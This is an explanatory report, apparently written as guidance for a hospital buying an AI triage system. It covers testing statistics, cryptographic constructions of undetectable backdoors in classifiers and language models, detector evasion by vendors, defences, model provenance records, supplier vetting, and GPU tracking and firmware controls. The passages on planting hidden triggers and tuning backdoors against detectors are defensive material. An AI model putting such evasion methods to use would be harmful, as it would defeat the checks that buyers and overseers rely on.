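| Starting suspicion | After a test that catches 10% | After a test that catches 80% | After a test that catches 99% |
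|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 17% | 1% |

Nobody knows how many vendors hide control features, so there is no reliable figure for the odds of a hidden channel before testing. A clean result multiplies those odds by 1 − *c*, whatever they were, so two people who start from different figures can still agree on the effect of the test.

If two tests each catch 80% of hidden channels and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%, so clean results on both lower a 1% suspicion to about 0.04%. If both miss the same channels, the second test adds nothing. A traffic recording and a search of the weights are less likely to miss the same channels than two sets of test prompts are.

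False alarms barely change the value of a clean result, but they matter a great deal when a test finds something. If the 80% test also flags 5% of honest systems, a flagged system has only about a 14% chance of having a hidden channel, so the hospital should investigate before accusing the vendor.

### How to estimate the catch rate

The hospital can estimate the catch rate by running a blind audit with many planted features and counting how many the testers find. It can't calculate the rate from a clean result.

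Small trials give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If testers find 8 of 10 planted features, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A clean result would then lower a starting suspicion of 1% to somewhere between about 0.6% and 0.03%. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 60 planted features and no misses to be 95% confident that the catch rate is above 95%.

The kind of planted feature matters even more than the number. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, but auditors without hints caught none of the narrow secret loyalties. If the hospital thinks a hidden feature is equally likely to be either kind and uses only these methods, its overall chance of catching one is about 44%.

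A detector can also become too specialised in the planted backdoors it was trained on. The 2023 survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a detector trained on the outputs of hundreds of clean and deliberately poisoned models. Such a detector may do well on new models poisoned in the same way but badly on others, so the hospital should test it on backdoors made by people who did not help build it.

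A skilled vendor can also run a published detector on its own model before delivery and adjust the backdoor until the detector finds nothing. The detector would then miss every backdoor that reaches the hospital, and a detection rate measured at 88% could fall to nearly zero. The hospital can get a more realistic estimate by paying a separate team to try to defeat its tests. It can also keep a copy of the weights and check them again when better methods appear, so the vendor would have to evade detectors that don't exist yet.

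### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can make the catch rate of some inspections close to zero. The basic results are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which covers classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans.

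"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that uses a digital signature. A secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the classifier answers as usual. If someone with the secret key hides a valid signature in an input, perhaps in the last digits of a loan amount, the check passes and the answer changes.

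This backdoor can be added to any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. A tester who can only send inputs can't feasibly find even one that the backdoored classifier treats differently from the original. Seeing the code doesn't help the tester find such an input, but it may reveal the check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

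The input also needs room for the signature. Patients' notes have plenty of room, but a form with ten numbers may not, and a very short signature would be easy to guess.

Their other backdoors can escape an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but this is proven only for networks with a single hidden layer and random features. In the main example, the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a rigged source, and telling the two sources apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A version for another type of network relies on a different hard problem, planted clique. These backdoors are easier to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

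Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, but their proof for inspectors with full access to the model is narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the Goldwasser framework needs weights from a known random distribution, and a pre-trained model's weights have no such known distribution. The full-access proof therefore doesn't cover a language model that a hospital downloads, though an inspector might still be unable to find a backdoor in it.

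Later work extended the proofs to other models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) assume that vendors routinely scramble their models to protect trade secrets. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, makes it impossible to efficiently tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. If a model is scrambled this way, even an inspector with all the weights could not detect the backdoor.

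For language models, the attacker can't alter the last digits of a number in the same way, so the construction also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. A doctor could read a note containing a hidden message without noticing it, and a tester would have almost no chance of writing such a note by accident.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. A hospital can also protect itself by refusing any model whose vendor has scrambled the weights.

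*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no obfuscation and hides in a frozen random first layer that compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker knows a secret pattern that greatly changes an input but barely changes the output. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guess whether the pattern is there. The researchers built a small working example with pictures of clothing, but common language models don't have this structure.

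| Construction | Models covered | What the inspector has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
| Rigged random weights (2022) | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
| Obfuscated model (2024) | Scrambled networks; language models, with a steganographic function | Weights | One-way functions and practical obfuscation exist |
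| Rigged first layer (2026) | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Weights | None for hiding the pattern; lattice problems are hard, so that others can't exploit it |

The proof requires only that obfuscation exists. The table adds the word "practical" because no vendor could use the method without practical obfuscation.

Someone who can only poison a model's training data has less power than these attackers. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that the secret rule behind such a backdoor can't be both easy to install and infeasible to learn. If training can teach the model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attackers could install a simple secret rule and defenders could learn it, but neither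 succeeded with a cryptographically hard one.

The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker can make such examples very rare. The proof also doesn't apply to a dishonest vendor, who can write to the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who post poisoned documents online than about the vendor.

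### Replies: remove the backdoor without finding it

Some defences work without detecting whether a backdoor exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct score is a fixed multiple of one measurement, and the vendor has planted a wrong score for a measurement of 130. The hospital can get the right score without asking about 130. It picks a random number, say 47, asks for the scores of 47 and 83, and adds them. The correct scores add up to the score for 130, and the vendor couldn't predict which numbers the hospital would use. If a few other scores are also wrong, the hospital can repeat this with new random numbers and take the median.

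The proofs in the 2024 paper cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. They probably don't cover ranking patients from free-text notes, because a hospital can't split a note about chest pain into two random notes and add the answers.

Another approach is to disrupt triggers by adding random noise to an input and averaging the model's answers. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues analyses this method, which defeats backdoors that depend on changes much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and adding enough noise to stop that may ruin the model's ordinary answers. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so the average would be wrong too.

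*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes related defences that clean each input or put a wrapper around the model. The hospital could round vital signs and have a separate program rewrite the notes in a standard form. This would stop the simplest version of the signature backdoor, because changing one character normally invalidates a digital signature, but an attacker can add error correction. Rewriting wouldn't stop a trigger based on meaning, such as a patient's employer, if the new notes still convey that information. The hospital would also have to check that rewriting doesn't remove medical details.

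Retraining the model on the hospital's own data may not help. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rebuild a neural network with one extra layer so that ordinary retraining doesn't change it. A hospital that retrained such a model would at least notice that its weights hadn't changed.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. The paper, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sets this up as a game. The attacker picks a normal model, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then builds a second model that answers the trigger differently but agrees with the first on nearly all inputs. The defender gets either the normal model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to tell which.

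The defender can use the model's answers to other inputs to predict how the normal model would answer a given input. If the actual answer differs from the prediction, the input is suspicious. Repeating the test with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, their chance of losing is roughly proportional to *d* × ε, up to the 50% expected from guessing. Here ε is the share of inputs on which the two models differ, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers this type of model can produce. A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against because it corrupts fewer of the sampled answers. If *d* is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in 10 million makes *d* × ε equal to 0.0001, so the defender almost always wins. A backdoor that affects one input in 1,000 makes it equal to 1, and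 the defender may have to guess.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence can work for every circuit of reasonable size. For decision trees of reasonable size, on evenly distributed inputs, they found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. Large language models lie somewhere between these cases, and the proofs don't show where.

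Assuming a random trigger is also generous, since a vendor can usually choose its own. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can choose the trigger could easily plant an undetectable backdoor. The assumption fits better if the vendor wants to be able to move any patient who pays, because it can't know in advance whose notes the backdoor must work on.

A hospital could instead ask the vendor to prove that it trained the model correctly. For the 2022 backdoors with rigged random weights, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, which the hospital could supply itself. But producing the proof takes much more computing than the training, and the proof works best when the hospital specifies the training method, which hospitals that buy finished models usually leave to the vendor.

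### What a possible backdoor adds to suspicion

A proof that someone could build a backdoor is not evidence that a vendor has built one, and a vendor that controls updates has much easier ways to change a system.

The hospital can still account for undetectable backdoors by splitting its original 1% suspicion into, say, 0.9% for hidden features that its tests could find and 0.1% for ones that they couldn't. A clean result from a test that catches 80% of the findable ones reduces the first part to 0.18% and leaves the second unchanged, for a total of about 0.28%. Better tests of the same kind could bring the total down to about 0.1%, but to go lower the hospital would need other evidence, such as records of who trained the model and how.

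## Check where the model and its components came from

Tests of the triage system can't find every hidden feature, so the hospital also needs evidence about the people who made it and the steps they followed. A supply-chain review collects this evidence from records, contracts, company registers and interviews. It can reveal that an unknown volunteer converted the weights, or that a data supplier changed owners last year, even if the product passes every test. But the vendor writes many of the records itself, so the review is less reliable if the vendor lies.

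### The list of software components

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from 13 other countries co-wrote, asks for each component's name, maker, version and hash, including components inside other components. Every new version of the software needs a new list. If information is missing, the vendor should state whether it doesn't know it or is withholding it, so the hospital can ask about whatever was withheld.

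The list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. When Andres Freund exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, an organisation with accurate lists could search them for the two bad versions and know within minutes which machines to check. Before then, the same lists would have shown a common component with a correct version number and hash. A vendor's own backdoor is even harder to find this way, because it can be in the vendor's main program, which the list correctly identifies as the vendor's work.

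The list may also carry a digital signature, which shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The hospital can check whether the list is complete by scanning the installed program with its own tool and comparing the results, but it can't do this with a hosted model. CISA also warns that hosted services change so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both vendors and customers.

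### The equivalent for a model

CISA's minimum list may leave out files that aren't code, and a vendor could argue that weights and training data are such files. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) cites CISA's broader position from 2023 that bills of materials should include AI models and the data they depend on. The hospital should explicitly ask for the weights and training data to be included.

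The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together national cyber agencies, has published voluntary guidance on the minimum an AI bill of materials should contain. For each model, the bill should give the companies that trained or adapted it, the earlier model it came from, the training methods and a hash of the weights. For each dataset, it should say where the data came from and how it was collected, processed and labelled. The bill should also describe data flows to outside services, which the hospital can compare with its own list of routes into the system.

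Many of these entries can link to the vendor's documentation, which may lack detail. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes an earlier tool, ALOHA, that generated such lists from the descriptions publishers post with their models. A trial on 312 Hugging Face models found incomplete descriptions that followed no common standard.

Medical data can't normally go into the list. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) instead proposes recording references to the datasets, the changes made to them and cryptographic fingerprints. An inspector who later visits the vendor can use the fingerprint to check whether the dataset on the vendor's computer is the one the list refers to. The fingerprint doesn't show what the dataset contains, so every entry could be correct even if 250 of 2 million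 patient notes were poisoned.

The University of Oxford tells staff to stop if they can't trace where a model came from and what it was trained on. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most leading models, because few developers disclose their full training data. The hospital may have to accept partial information about the base model but insist on a full account of the medical data that the triage vendor added.

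### Signed model files

Publishers can sign a hash of a model's files with a secret key, as vendors do with updates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist from an industry body, asks developers to sign every version before release. Someone should then verify the signature whenever the model changes hands or is loaded from storage. Developers should also recalculate the hashes at least once a year to detect unauthorised changes.

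A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is harmless.

The hospital also has to trust that nobody stole the private signing key and that it has the right public key. It should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who replaced the model there could replace the public key too.

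### Records of the build and the training

A build provenance record is a signed statement of which source files, tools and machines produced a program. For ordinary software, the hospital can check the record by repeating the build and confirming that the two programs are identical bit for bit. Retraining a large model costs too much, so who wrote the record matters more.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself and acts as a neutral observer. It records the datasets, base model, settings, software environment and finished weights, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account. Atlas, an earlier system, records a model's history using transparency logs and protected areas inside computer chips.

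The hospital could ask the triage vendor to do its medical training on such a platform, but it would then have to trust the platform's operator instead of the vendor on this point. The record would cover only the training done there, so if the vendor started from a public model, the platform would record which model it was but not how its developer trained it.

### Proving how a model was trained

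Researchers have looked for ways to check a training record without trusting whoever wrote it. In one approach, the developer keeps a training transcript containing the data, the program, the random choices and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An inspector repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks that the resulting weights agree with the saved ones.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed an additional check that takes less computation. Models briefly do better on data they have just been trained on, so the inspector can test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data that the transcript lists as used just before that copy was saved.

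If the transcript has 1,000 segments and the inspector repeats 50 of them at random, the check takes about 5% of the original training compute, but a vendor that tampered with a single segment has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The inspector should always include the last segments, where a late addition would be easiest to make. Even a completely accurate transcript doesn't clear the model. The training data it records may contain poisoned documents, so someone still has to search that data.

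Different chips can round numbers differently, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches in the comparison, and a dishonest developer might hide changes among them. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the trainer record how it rounded certain numbers so that the inspector could round them the same way. They got identical results on three types of graphics processor, with models of up to 117 million weights.

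A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed a stated training procedure without revealing the data or the weights. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024. An inspector can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

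Both demonstrations used models far smaller than the ones a hospital would probably buy, which have billions of weights. For the triage model, the hospital could realistically request only a transcript of the final medical training, which is much shorter than the original training and so cheaper to repeat.

### A model with parts from three suppliers

Suppose the triage vendor didn't train its model from scratch. It took a base model from a large Chinese developer and an adapter from a German medical start-up. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. The vendor then merged the two and used a volunteer's conversion tool to make the result fit on cheaper hardware. The hospital could check it like this:

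1. **Check the base.** An engineer downloads it from the original publisher, verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one in the vendor's bill of materials.
2. **Check the adapter.** The engineer verifies the start-up's signature, confirms which version of the base the adapter was made for, and asks for records of its training data.
3. **Repeat the merge and the conversion.** The engineer does this on an isolated machine with the same version of the tool, then compares the result with the file on the hospital's server.
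4. **Check the tool.** A tampered tool, like a tampered compiler, would give matching hashes. The engineer can read its source code or convert the model with a second tool. Different tools may round differently, so here the engineer compares the weights and the answers instead of the hashes.
5. **Test the converted model.** The fixed prompts and the search for triggers should use the file that will rank patients.

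The third step matters because merging and conversion change the weights, so the finished file's hash no longer matches anything the two publishers signed. Both are fixed calculations with no training, so repeating them with the same tool and settings will usually produce the same file.

Testing only the original base model can miss hidden behaviour. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once a user converts it to a lower precision. The volunteer's tool could trigger this behaviour even if nobody had tampered with the tool. The adapter needs checking too, despite its small size. Silicon Sands News notes that a 10-megabyte adapter can steer a model with 70 billion weights.

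If all the checks succeed, the hospital knows that its file came from this base and this adapter, but it still has to trust both publishers about what they contain. It may also have to ask specifically about the conversion, because the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's examples of a model's producers include pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning companies but not whoever converted the file. The Cloud Security Alliance calls conversion a critical risk point, but its guidance for auditing developers on conversion describes the duties of companies that run models for others, so it gives an auditor little help.

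### Assess the suppliers and their staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of controls that would help AI developers withstand attacks by the most capable states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5. Most of its supplier controls concern hardware and refer readers to general US government guidance. The hospital can still turn these controls, and those of the Cloud Security Alliance, into questions.

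| Question for the triage vendor | Thiergart and colleagues | Cloud Security Alliance | What the answer leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are your suppliers, and what depends on each? | SR-13 | STA-08 | That the list is complete |
| Who owns or influences them? | SR-6 | STA-11, location only | Informal influence, later sales |
| Do your security terms also bind their subcontractors? | SR-3(3) | STA-14 | That someone enforces the terms |
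| Do you examine components before accepting them or their updates? | SR-5(2) | MDS-02 | Anything the examination misses |
| Who can change the weights, and does it take two people? | AC-3(2), PS-3 | MDS-01, in general terms | That the two don't work together |
| Can an outside auditor check all this? | SR-6 | A&A-02, STA-11 | What happens between audits |

The hospital can check the vendor's answer about ownership against company registers. These usually show who owns a company on paper, but not who lends it money or buys most of its products. SR-6 covers foreign ownership, control and influence, as well as how well a supplier checks its own suppliers. The contract should require the vendor to report any change in ownership after the sale.

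A company can also have good policies and ignore them, so the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to interview staff and sample actual models and records as well as read the procedures. If the vendor claims that two people approve every change to the weights, the auditor can pick ten changes from the log and ask to see both approvals for each.

Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting a developer's staff into five levels by their access to the most sensitive models and systems. The company would rescreen staff at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13 months. At least one person from the highest level would have to take part in any operation on the weights that needs two approvals. The researchers acknowledge that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can, and that developers may need government help.

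These controls mainly protect a developer from spies and disloyal employees. They are weaker against the developer itself, because a manager can order both people to approve a change. The two-person rule still helps the hospital because a secret order would involve more people, any of whom might refuse or reveal it. The log would also give investigators the names of people to question.

### When the law can overrule an honest supplier

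A supplier may pass every background check and still have to act against its customers. Such a check on Anthropic would not have predicted the June shutoff, because the decision came from outside the company.

Some government orders to vendors are secret. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Britain can order companies to maintain the technical ability to hand over data, and can forbid them to reveal the order. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after reportedly receiving such an order. A contract that requires the vendor to warn its customers doesn't help if the law forbids the warning.

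The hospital should therefore ask which governments can give orders to each supplier, and what the supplier could do if it received one. The Chinese developer in the example can't change a base model that the hospital has already downloaded, but the triage vendor can send an update next month. A legal order to the vendor is so the more pressing risk for the installed system, even if the vendor is a local company with an excellent reputation.

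### Country of origin

Rejecting products from certain countries is the simplest screen, but Silicon Sands News calls it a weak test because a domestic vendor can also deliver a poisoned model. A product's label also may not reveal where its underlying model came from. According to the newsletter, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face from Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. A hospital that bans Chinese AI could easily buy a local triage product built on one of them.

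The screen also reveals little about whether someone could cut off the hospital's access. European customers who chose an American supplier over a Chinese one still lost access to Fable 5 in June. A second supplier under a different government would protect the hospital better, provided the hospital has practised changing suppliers and can do it quickly. SR-3(1) in the SL5 draft recommends diverse suppliers for similar reasons.

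It is still reasonable to consider origin. Buyers have no record of secret orders to inspect, so the best evidence available may be which government could issue them. A hostile government could also order many of its companies to act at the same time, for example at the start of a war, when the hospital would have the most trouble replacing them. If something goes wrong, a buyer is more likely to get documents or compensation from a company that its own courts can reach.

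A vendor's origin can affect the buyer's starting estimate of the risk. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of a hidden feature at 1% for most vendors and 5% for a vendor under a hostile government. If a test that catches 80% of hidden features finds nothing, the 5% falls to about 1%, the starting estimate for other vendors. If the test catches only 10%, a clean result lowers the estimate to only about 4.5%, so origin matters more when tests are poor. But a buyer can easily inflate the starting estimate for a country it dislikes.

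A defence ministry that fears a particular state has good reason to exclude that state's suppliers from systems it can't test well. For the hospital, tracing each part is better than banning suppliers by country, because which countries matter depends on how the model is deployed. If the vendor hosts the triage model, the most important governments are those that can order the vendor or its cloud provider to cut the service or hand over data. If the model runs on an isolated server with fixed weights, the hospital should look more closely at who trained the base model and the adapter, since their work is already in the system.

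## Check AI chips and firmware for tracking and remote disabling

The hospital can trace every file in its triage system and still know little about the chip that runs it. Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia makes most of those used for AI. A buyer wants to know whether a GPU reveals its location and whether anyone can switch it off or slow it down remotely.

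### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia made less powerful to sell in China under US export rules. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the H20's backdoor risks and submit supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in advanced chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature.

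Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the chips contain kill switches or spyware, arguing that a secret switch would help hackers. In December 2025 Nvidia repeated that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

Neither the Chinese regulator nor Nvidia gave outsiders much to check. The regulator's public notice named no circuit, firmware version or network address. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips, since it wants its own chipmakers to grow. Nvidia, like Huawei, faced the problem that documents can't prove a product has no backdoor.

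Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* cites two people who said US authorities had secretly put trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. A buyer could find such a tracker by searching the packaging and the server, but not by examining the GPU itself.

Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The US later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling it there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By December 2026, there was still no public technical evidence that the H20 contains a backdoor.

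### American plans to locate chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad, in order to stop smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals ("pings") from the chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

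In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded that the checks are feasible, at a nontrivial cost.

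Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors GPUs, was optional when the company announced it in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's denial was about hardware, so the requirement doesn't contradict it, but neoclouds outside the US will no longer be able to decline tracking.

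### How a location check by signal delay works

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays, among other data, to estimate where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would be a poor choice because the signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

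A delay check uses a "landmark" server, a trusted computer whose location is known:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The signal travels there and back no faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds comes from at most 150 × *t* km away.

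Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. A reply after 4 milliseconds shows the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a busy network. The landmark therefore tests the chip many times and uses the fastest reply. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answers, but can't make it look nearer. Forwarding the message through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help either, since the detour adds time.

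The smuggler can cheat by extracting the private key and installing it on a computer near the landmark. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the check also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

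For an honest buyer, the check reveals the chip's approximate location and when it is online, but not the data it processes. The buyer should ask who runs the landmarks. CSET recommends a third party certified by the US export control agency. This would keep the records away from the chipmaker but would not reassure a buyer who distrusts the US government.

### Why a location report is not an off switch

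A chip only has to sign a message to respond to a location check. Disabling it remotely also requires that it shut down on command or run only with authorization. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, a think tank that supports location checks, describes remote lock-down and throttling as later steps that would need further mechanisms on the chip.

| Feature | What the chip does | What happens if the buyer cuts the connection |
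|---|---|---|
| Location check | Signs a timed message | The chip keeps working and can't be located |
| Remote off switch | Obeys a command to stop | The command can't arrive |
| Operating licence | Works only with a valid licence | The chip stops when the licence runs out |
| Built-in limit | Slows or blocks certain calculations | The limit still applies |

Foster plans to propose a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its own licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

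The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, claims on its page *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily.

At least one chip maker has sold a product with a built-in limit on its use. In 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran them at about half speed. Nvidia announced the limit, which was meant to keep the cards available for gamers. The company said a secure handshake between the driver (the program that operates the card), the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. Weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limit.

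Researchers have proposed stronger chip controls for international agreements on AI. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to the AI chip that could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024, they estimated that one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend caution with devices that both check and enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

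### Why the signing key gives control

When a GPU starts, a small program stored permanently in the chip checks the firmware's digital signature and runs the firmware only if it was signed with the maker's private key. This process, called secure boot, keeps intruders from installing their own firmware.

Signature checks prevent even the owner from changing a chip's firmware. From 2014 the volunteers behind Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, found that new cards accepted only firmware signed by Nvidia for functions that included setting the chip's speed. Cards running Nouveau were therefore stuck at low speeds.

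Whoever holds the private key can sign firmware that halves the GPU's speed on a certain date, and every chip of that model will accept it. An H20 that left the factory without a kill switch could still receive one in a firmware update. Secure boot would not detect the kill switch, because the signature would be valid.

The key holder still has to get the firmware onto the chip, usually through a driver package or an update from the server's maker. A hospital can block this route by refusing updates. If it installs a bad update, it may not be able to undo it, because some chips can never run older firmware once they have run a newer version.

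Attackers can also steal keys. In 2022 hackers stole certificates that Nvidia had used to sign its Windows drivers, and criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look genuine. The hospital should therefore also ask its suppliers about the firmware key.

### Read the firmware and watch the management port

An engineer can copy a GPU's firmware by connecting a reader directly to the memory chip that stores it. This is safer than copying it through the GPU, since altered firmware could return a clean copy. The engineer then compares the copy with the maker's published file and with the firmware on a card from another dealer, ignoring areas that hold serial numbers and card-specific settings.

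As with the server's circuit boards, this can reveal tampering during delivery but not something the maker puts in every card. Some of the firmware may be encrypted, in which case the engineer can compare it but not read it. The reader also doesn't reach the program fixed inside the chip.

Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators turn the server on or off and install software remotely, even when the main machine is off. In 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software that let attackers log in without a password, and CISA later confirmed that attackers were exploiting it.

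The hospital should put this controller on its own network with no route to the internet and include its port in the traffic recording. A GPU normally reaches the internet only through its server, so the same recording should capture the GPU's messages.

Engineers should also time the hospital's fixed test cases when they repeat them, because a limit can slow one kind of work without changing any answer. A general speed test would not have revealed the RTX 3060's limit on cryptocurrency mining.

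### What attestation confirms

In remote attestation, hardware provides signed evidence about the software it is running. In Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, a program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and reports a pass or fail. The software repeats this daily or on request.

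Attestation is good at detecting firmware that a thief or a dishonest dealer has altered, but it doesn't protect against Nvidia, which makes the chip, writes the firmware, supplies the reference values and judges the result. If Nvidia signed firmware with a hidden limit and added matching reference values, the GPU would pass.

The service supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest GPU families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H20 belongs to the older Hopper family, so its owners can't use this check.

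Nvidia says that the program on the server only reads data and can't change the GPU's configuration. The buyer can check this, because Nvidia publishes the source code and lets users save a sample of the collected data on their own machine. A cautious buyer can build the program from that code.

### Test or open a random sample of chips

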